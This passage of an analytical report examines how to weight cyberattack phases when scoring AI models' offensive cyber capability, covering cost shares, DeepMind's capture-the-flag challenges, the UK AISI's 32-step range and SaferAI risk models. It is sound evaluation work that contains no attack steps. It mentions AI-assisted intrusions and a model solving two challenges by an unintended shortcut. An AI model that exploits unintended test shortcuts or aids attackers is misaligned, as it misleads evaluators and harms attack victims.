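Amdahl's formula works for human-days even if several phases run at once, but it can fail for elapsed time. Suppose one person spends 40 days on reconnaissance while a colleague spends 30 days on weaponization, and then both spend ten days on the attack itself. The operation lasts 50 days. If AI does all the weaponization, the group saves 30 human-days, but the operation still lasts 50 days because reconnaissance still takes 40.

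The order of the automated tasks matters too. Economists have studied this for work in general with weak-link models, in which one poor or scarce input limits the whole product. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces these models to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model and notes that economists now use them to argue that weak links limit what AI adds to productivity. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on the same model and adds the cost of handing work from one worker to the next. Once AI passes a threshold of quality, a firm can automate a whole chain of tasks at once, so much of the benefit arrives only then.

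Neither paper is about cyberattacks, but the argument also applies to them. Suppose AI performs five tasks in a row, and an operator spends half an hour checking each result before the next task begins. The checks take two and a half hours in total. If the AI becomes reliable enough for the operator to check only the final result, checking takes half an hour, even though the AI does the same five tasks. A small improvement in reliability could therefore save an attacker more than automating another phase would.

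### Switching to another route

Cost shares describe the attacks that people chose when the old costs applied. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes those costs, and a simple example shows what this does to the arithmetic. An attacker can get what they want in two ways:

| Route | Human-days before AI | Human-days if weaponization is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees (no weaponization) | 60 | 60 |
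| Using a new exploit (70 days of weaponization, 30 of other work) | 100 | 37 |

Before AI, the attacker deceives employees instead of using an exploit, because deception takes 40 days less. When AI makes weaponization faster, the attacker switches to the exploit and saves 23 days, or 38%. Amdahl's law predicts no saving, because weaponization takes 0% of the time in the original attack and the law doesn't account for the switch.

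Applying the law to the exploit route is just as misleading. That route now takes 63% fewer days, but the attacker would never have spent the original 100 days on it because a shorter route was available. The saving is the difference between the shortest route before automation and the shortest route after. If the time needed for weaponization had only halved, the exploit route would have taken 65 days and the attacker would have saved nothing.

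An evaluator therefore needs to include some attacks that are rare today because one phase is too expensive. These attacks are the most likely to become common once that phase gets cheap, but they appear least often in records of past intrusions.

### New attackers

The largest errors may come from phases that are cheap for the groups able to do them but require a rare skill. For example, a phase might account for only 5% of an attack's cost but require a skill that only 50 groups have, while another 950 groups could manage every other phase. If AI does this phase for free, each of the 50 groups saves 5%, but the number of groups able to attack rises from 50 to 1,000.

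It is still disputed whether AI has had this effect. Anthropic concluded from the GTG-1002 case that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now potentially carry out attacks on a similar scale. But GTG-1002 was well resourced, so the case shows what a capable group can do with AI, and the claim about weaker groups is a prediction.

Hughes and colleagues found little sign of such a change on the forums. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI coding tools, and the people who benefited most from AI could already program. Learning to hack was also a social activity, and newcomers valued the contacts they made as much as the knowledge. AI had made the most difference in areas that criminals had already largely automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

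Amdahl's law may explain part of this. If a criminal can download a working tool, writing code is a tiny share of the cost of an attack, so making it free saves almost nothing. The skill barrier was also already low for these attacks, so AI can't lower it much.

But the forum study deliberately leaves out states and serious organised crime, whose attacks depend more on custom tools, and it appeared in March 2026, before some of that year's most striking cases. The two undergraduates whose group used AI agents to search for zero-days are closer to what Anthropic predicted. A handful of such cases can't show how many people AI has enabled to attack. Researchers would need to count the attackers who complete an attack they couldn't have carried out before, and that number can't be worked out from forum posts or the cost of the average attack.

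## How should phase weights guide the testing of AI models?

Evaluators can use phase weights to choose what to test and to decide how much each result counts. To choose tests, they should combine a phase's cost share with how uncertain they are about what AI can do in that phase. To score results, they need only the cost shares and the savings from AI, but the score can change threefold depending on how they average the costs. Google uses a cost model to interpret its tests, and the UK government's testers count the steps a model completes. Neither appears to have published a score weighted by cost.

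### Choosing what to test

A test is useful if its result could change the evaluator's estimate. If earlier tests have already shown what AI can do in an expensive phase, another test of that phase adds little.

For each phase, the evaluator can write down a low and a high estimate of the fraction of its cost that AI removes. Multiplying the gap between the two by the cost share shows how far this phase could still move the estimate for the whole attack. The cost shares below come from the expert survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, and the estimates for AI are invented:

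| Phase | Cost share | Cost that AI removes | Possible change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 10–90% | 14 points |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 20–80% | 12 points |
| Weaponization | 36% | 60–70% | 4 points |
| Installation | 3% | 0–100% | 3 points |

Weaponization costs twice as much as actions on objectives, but the evaluator here already knows fairly well how much AI helps with weaponization. The next test should therefore cover actions on objectives. The evaluator has no idea how much AI helps with installation, but that phase costs so little that even a surprising result would hardly change the total.

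If the evaluator knows nothing about AI's ability in any phase, every range is 0–100% and the cost shares alone determine which phases to test first. Google DeepMind was in roughly this position when it built its tests around bottlenecks. Tests also differ in price, so an evaluator with a fixed budget should divide the possible change by what the test costs to build and run.

### The weighted saving

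To combine results from several phases, let w be the weight of a phase and r the fraction of its cost that AI removes:

Weighted saving = Σ (w × r), summed over all phases

Suppose that model A removes 10% of the cost of weaponization and 80% of the cost of actions on objectives, while model B does the reverse. Neither helps with any other phase. The table uses the three sets of weights calculated earlier from the survey:

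| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the shares | 18% | 31% |
| Share of the average dollars | 53% | 26% |
| Share of the average dollars, without SolarWinds in the last phase | 10% | 51% |

For model A, the first row is 0.36 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.80, or about 0.18. The second is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.63 × 0.80, or about 0.53. Both rows use the same test results and differ only in the phase weights.

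Averaging shares instead of dollars also changes which model looks more dangerous, from model A to model B. Shares are better for describing a typical attack and dollars for estimating the total cost of a fixed set of attacks, but a reader who sees only one score can't tell how much the result depends on that choice.

The formula also assumes that AI removes the same fraction of a phase's cost in every attack, which won't always be true. A model that sorts stolen documents well could save a lot of work in the last phase of SolarWinds and none in the last phase of NotPetya, which ran automatically.

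### How DeepMind turned bottlenecks into 50 challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues took their 50 challenges from the private library of the company Pattern Labs, so the solutions were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or solving a security problem. Some challenges tested a single skill, such as exploiting one flaw or avoiding detection, and others required several skills in a simulated network.

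Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 turns per challenge and could enter one command in each. It solved both of the simplest challenges, which mainly checked whether it could follow instructions. It also solved 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The numbers solved by skill follow from the published percentages and the group sizes worked out earlier:

| Skill | Solved | Success rate |
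|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Malware development | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Information gathering | 1 of 9 | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 1 of 16 | 6.25% |

The groups are so small that one more success in information gathering would have doubled its rate, so the difference between the last two rows means little. The gap between operational security and exploitation is more informative. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that staying hidden depended less than exploitation did on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. The model often made simple syntax errors, and it tended to fall back on generic strategies or repeat small variations of an approach that had already failed.

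They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but later models did far better on the same kind of test.

### Was the "cost differential score" ever computed?

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a "cost differential score", meant to be higher the more a model could reduce the cost of attacks, but they published no values for it. Their heat map shows potential cost reductions for six types of attack and seven phases, but it uses colours without numbers.

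The published figures allow a rough estimate of the weighted saving if each success rate is treated as the fraction of cost removed. Information gathering matches reconnaissance, and Rodriguez and colleagues link operational security mainly to installation and to command and control. Weaponization is harder to match because the broad definition includes both exploits, where the model succeeded 6.25% of the time, and malware, where it succeeded 30% of the time. With the survey's average shares, the weighted saving is about 9% using the exploitation rate for weaponization and about 17% using the malware rate.

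None of the four skills corresponds directly to delivery or to actions on objectives, so this calculation counts both phases as zero. Together they make up about 26% of the average cost, and if the model had removed all of that cost, the upper figure would have been 43%. A range of 9% to 43% is too wide to be much use, which may be one reason nobody published a single score.

### Why a success rate isn't a saving

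Success rates are a poor substitute for savings in any case, because failed runs cost the attacker something. Suppose that a task takes a person h hours. The attacker lets the AI try first, spends k hours checking the result, and does the task by hand if the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds with probability p and its running cost is negligible, the expected time is k + (1 − p) × h. The fraction of the work that the attacker saves is then:

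r = p − k / h

For a task of eight hours with one hour of checking, a success rate of 90% saves 77.5% of the work, and a rate of 40% saves 27.5%. A rate of 6.25%, Gemini 2.0 Flash's result on exploitation, makes the task slightly longer, so under these assumptions the model would have saved an attacker nothing in that phase.

The formula can also underestimate a model's help to an attacker. A model that finds a flaw but can't write the exploit fails the challenge, even though a person could finish the work. Evaluators could measure this partial help by recording how long an expert needs to complete a failed attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to include human expert baselines in the benchmark. With a human time for every challenge, an evaluator could calculate savings in human-days instead of counting solved challenges.

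### What Google did next

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) comes closest to following up on the cost approach. For each of more than ten major attacks, one or two experts estimated the cost of every phase, and Google then estimated what proportion of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Calculating the weighted saving requires these two estimates. Google used them to interpret its test results and to judge how well its safeguards worked, but did not publish them or combine them with the test results into a score.

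The tests cover four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and operational security. Google says it wants them to measure how much, on average, a model would reduce costs for someone attempting a high-impact attack. By November 2025, it was concentrating on the 12 hard challenges among the original 50. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, including two where it found an unintended shortcut. Google had also retired its other cybersecurity tests because they added little information. Dropping tests whose results nobody doubts is sensible, for the reason given above.

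Google's scoring method makes these results hard to convert into savings. Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if at least one attempt works. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, its chance of solving the challenge is 18% with 10 attempts and 98% with 200. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can do something at all, but an attacker's saving depends on the success rate per attempt and on how easily the attacker can recognise a successful one.

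Google also commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate attacks from beginning to end and cover all seven attack types in the original framework. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, though its success rate on the separate skills was 92%. An evaluator who ran only one of the two sets of tests would have missed this gap. Long chains can produce such a gap even when each step is fairly reliable. A model that has an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each step completes a 32-step chain only 19% of the time.

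Attackers could still reduce their costs despite the 0% completion rate, because a person could help the model past the step where it fails. An evaluator needs both measures, because the weighted saving is more relevant to attackers who work alongside AI and the completion rate is more relevant to attacks that run without people.

Google's experts reviewed the results and decided that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but not the level it considers critical. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a short summary of tests on that model, reports the same result. It also accounts for the price of running the model, which most tests ignore. With that price included, the model did considerably worse in its "Deep Think" mode, which uses more computing time on each problem, than in its normal mode. A weighted saving should likewise subtract what the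 attacker pays for AI.

In October, Google published its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, praised the report's length but often couldn't tell what the scores meant. Cost weights could make the cybersecurity scores clearer, since "saves 30 human-days out of 100" is easier to understand than a count of solved challenges.

### The UK's 32-step attack

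The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that isolated challenges leave out the difficulty of a whole attack. It built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder.

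Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven incomplete attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished the same range in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

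AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the amount of text the model processes. This gives every step a weight of 1/32, or about 3%, whether an expert needs five minutes or five hours for it. A model that completes 22 steps gets 69% on this measure, but if those steps would take an expert 8 of the total 20 hours, it has done only 40% of the work.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from the same range but groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, which changes the weights again. If all milestones count equally, a step that is its own milestone counts four times as much as a step in a milestone of four. The time experts need for each step would give better weights, and collecting those times would take little effort compared with building the range.

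The range also requires far less human time than a major attack. Its 20 hours equal 2.5 human-days, while the average attack in the expert survey took about 164, even without the very large last phase of SolarWinds. The range therefore requires about 1.5% as much work as the survey's experts expected for a major attack. Much of the difference is probably preparation, such as studying a particular target and developing new exploits and malware. Success on the range is strong evidence that AI can link many steps together, but weak evidence about whether it can do this preparation.

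Tests should also account for defenders. Agents in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) completed some realistic attack tasks, but they often failed at long sequences of steps after the break-in and set off honeypots, which are decoy systems that alert the defender. A test without honeypots gives a careless attack the same score as a quiet one. This is a serious omission when the simulated attackers are spies, whose largest cost may be the risk of exposure.

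### Do current tests use cost weights?

The industry's own guidance stops short of numbers. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends "bottleneck assessments" of five abilities:

| Ability | Closest phase |
|---|---|
| Planning an attack and gathering information | Reconnaissance |
| Discovering a new zero-day exploit | Weaponization |
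| Developing complex malware | Weaponization |
| Gaining more control inside a system | Actions on objectives |
| Attacking a well-defended target without human help | All phases |

Matching these abilities to phases is an interpretation, but it fits the expert survey quite well, since these three phases had the highest average shares. The Forum doesn't say how much each ability should count. It advises companies to judge all the evidence together and admits that nobody yet knows which combination shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

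Some companies use thresholds that a model can meet with a single ability, rather than a weighted sum. As of January 2026, OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity applied to a model that could automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. In a weighted sum using the survey's average shares, a model that could do all of weaponization but nothing else would score only 36%. The weighted sum is better for measuring how much existing attackers save, but the either-or rule makes more sense if a single ability could let many new people attack.

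Expert judgement can take account of things no formula includes, but it is hard for outsiders to check. A company could leave the final decision to its experts and publish a weighted saving alongside it, so that readers could see when the two conflicted.

### Murray and colleagues' alternative

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, published a different method for connecting tests to risk. They estimated how AI changes an attacker's chance of success at each step, rather than how it changes the cost. Their nine models cover phishing, data theft, access brokers, denial of service, ransomware against small and large companies, attacks on small and large infrastructure, and state espionage.

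Two existing sets of tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, link these models to tests. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. The estimators looked at the hardest task that an AI model could solve and judged what this implied for each ATT&CK tactic. For example, they might estimate that an AI model able to exploit a certain flaw would raise an attacker's chance of initial access from 20% to 30%.

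Murray and colleagues approached 43 human experts, nine of whom provided the estimates for the model of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

The summary of results lists execution (running malicious code), impact and initial access as the tactics that gained the most from AI. The detailed analysis adds lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern wasn't consistent, and in some models AI lowered the chance of initial access.

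### Why the two rankings differ

Weaponization leads the cost ranking, but its nearest ATT&CK tactic, resource development, isn't among the tactics that gained most. The main reason is that the two methods measure different things. Murray and colleagues calculate how much each tactic contributes to the rise in an attack's chance of success. When every tactic improves, the calculation is:

Contribution = ln(chance with AI / chance without AI) / sum of these logarithms over all tactics

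They use logarithms because the chances multiply, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. In this invented attack, AI halves the cost of weaponization and also improves the attacker's chances in the other two phases:

| | Weaponization | Delivery | Actions on objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost share without AI | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Chance of success without AI | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of success with AI | 100% | 30% | 88% |
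| Contribution to the rise in success | 0% | 81% | 19% |
| Cost saved, of 100 human-days | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Weaponization accounts for all of the saving, but it doesn't contribute to the rise in success because its chance of success was already 100%, as in some of Murray and colleagues' models. Murray and colleagues count better preparation as a higher chance of success in later steps. If AI writes malware that security software doesn't recognise, the improvement may therefore appear under execution. To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues also didn't ask for new estimates where the chance of success was already at least 85%.

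An evaluator can combine the two measures by dividing the effort an attempt takes by its chance of success. If every failed attempt takes the full effort, a success in this example takes 625 human-days on average without AI (100 / 0.16). The reduced effort for weaponization alone would lower that to 406, and the better chances of success alone would lower it to 379. Together they would lower it to 246. Real attackers reuse their tools after a failure, so an evaluator would have to adjust the calculation. It still shows why neither ranking is enough by itself.

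### How far to trust the risk models

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, partly because they used simulated experts. In the one case where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk. The ranking of tactics depends on probabilities, so it may be more reliable than the totals, but one comparison isn't enough to show that this holds for the other eight models.

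Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures how well a model deceives people, so the estimators had to guess that from its technical skills. The risk models also treat each tactic as a complete success or a complete failure, and they don't account for defenders responding to AI. "State-of-the-art" AI in the study means the best available in October 2025, when AI models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

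The cost survey also has limits, since its panel was small and it has no information about failure, so it isn't a better choice than the risk models. The risk models are more useful for finding steps where attackers often fail, and the survey is more useful for finding steps that take a lot of work. If a phase ranks near the top of both lists, evaluators have a good reason to test it first. Actions on objectives comes closest to ranking high on both, because impact, lateral movement and privilege escalation all largely belong to it.

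### A procedure for evaluators

Testers first need to decide whose attacks the weights describe. Suppose AI removes 90% of the cost of weaponization and 20% of the cost of actions on objectives. With the survey's average shares, the weighted saving is 36%. It is 12% for the ransomware affiliate in the earlier example, who spent 40% on access and 60% on work inside networks before any ransom arrived. A single set of weights would hide this difference, so each type of attacker needs its own.

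Every weight should also have a range. For the attacks in the expert survey, the three ways of averaging provide a first one:

| Phase | Range of weights | Weight for choosing tests | Tests, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 25–63% | 35% | 18 |
| Reconnaissance | 5–19% | 19% | 9 |
| Actions on objectives | 5–63% | 17% | 9 |
| Exploitation | 2–10% | 10% | 5 |
| Delivery | 2–8% | 8% | 4 |
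| Command and control | 2–6% | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 1–3% | 5% | 2 |

The evaluator can then check whether a decision depends on the weights. If a company adds safeguards for any model with a weighted saving above 20%, model B from the earlier table needs them under all three sets of weights, while model A needs them under only one. For model A, the company should look for better cost data or add the safeguards as a precaution. It should not pick whichever weights give the more convenient answer, and fixing the weights before the tests begin would remove the temptation to do so.

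The third column gives every phase at least 5% of the tests, which raises installation from 3% to 5% and lowers the others slightly. A minimum is worthwhile because a cheap phase may still need a rare skill, and because a model's ability in an untested phase can change without anyone noticing. The 5% is a judgement, and a larger budget would allow a higher minimum. The minimum should affect only the choice of tests, because using it in the weighted saving would make installation look more expensive than it is.

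The table is a starting point for an evaluator who knows nothing about AI's ability in any phase. As results come in, evaluators should shift testing towards phases with both a large cost share and large remaining uncertainty. Publishing the results for each phase would let other people apply their own weights.

Finally, the weights need a revision date. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety framework since May 2024, seven to nine months apart, so reviewing the weights every six months wouldn't be excessive. A sudden improvement in test results should trigger an earlier review, even if no new product has been released, because AISI saw the number of completed attempts double between two versions of the same model.

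When the weights change, the evaluator should score at least one model with both the old and the new set. With the survey's average shares, model B has a weighted saving of 31%. If attackers' own use of AI then makes weaponization ten times cheaper, that phase's share falls to about 5%, and the same results give model B a weighted saving of 7%. Without both scores, a reader could mistake the effect of the new weights for a drop in the model's capability.
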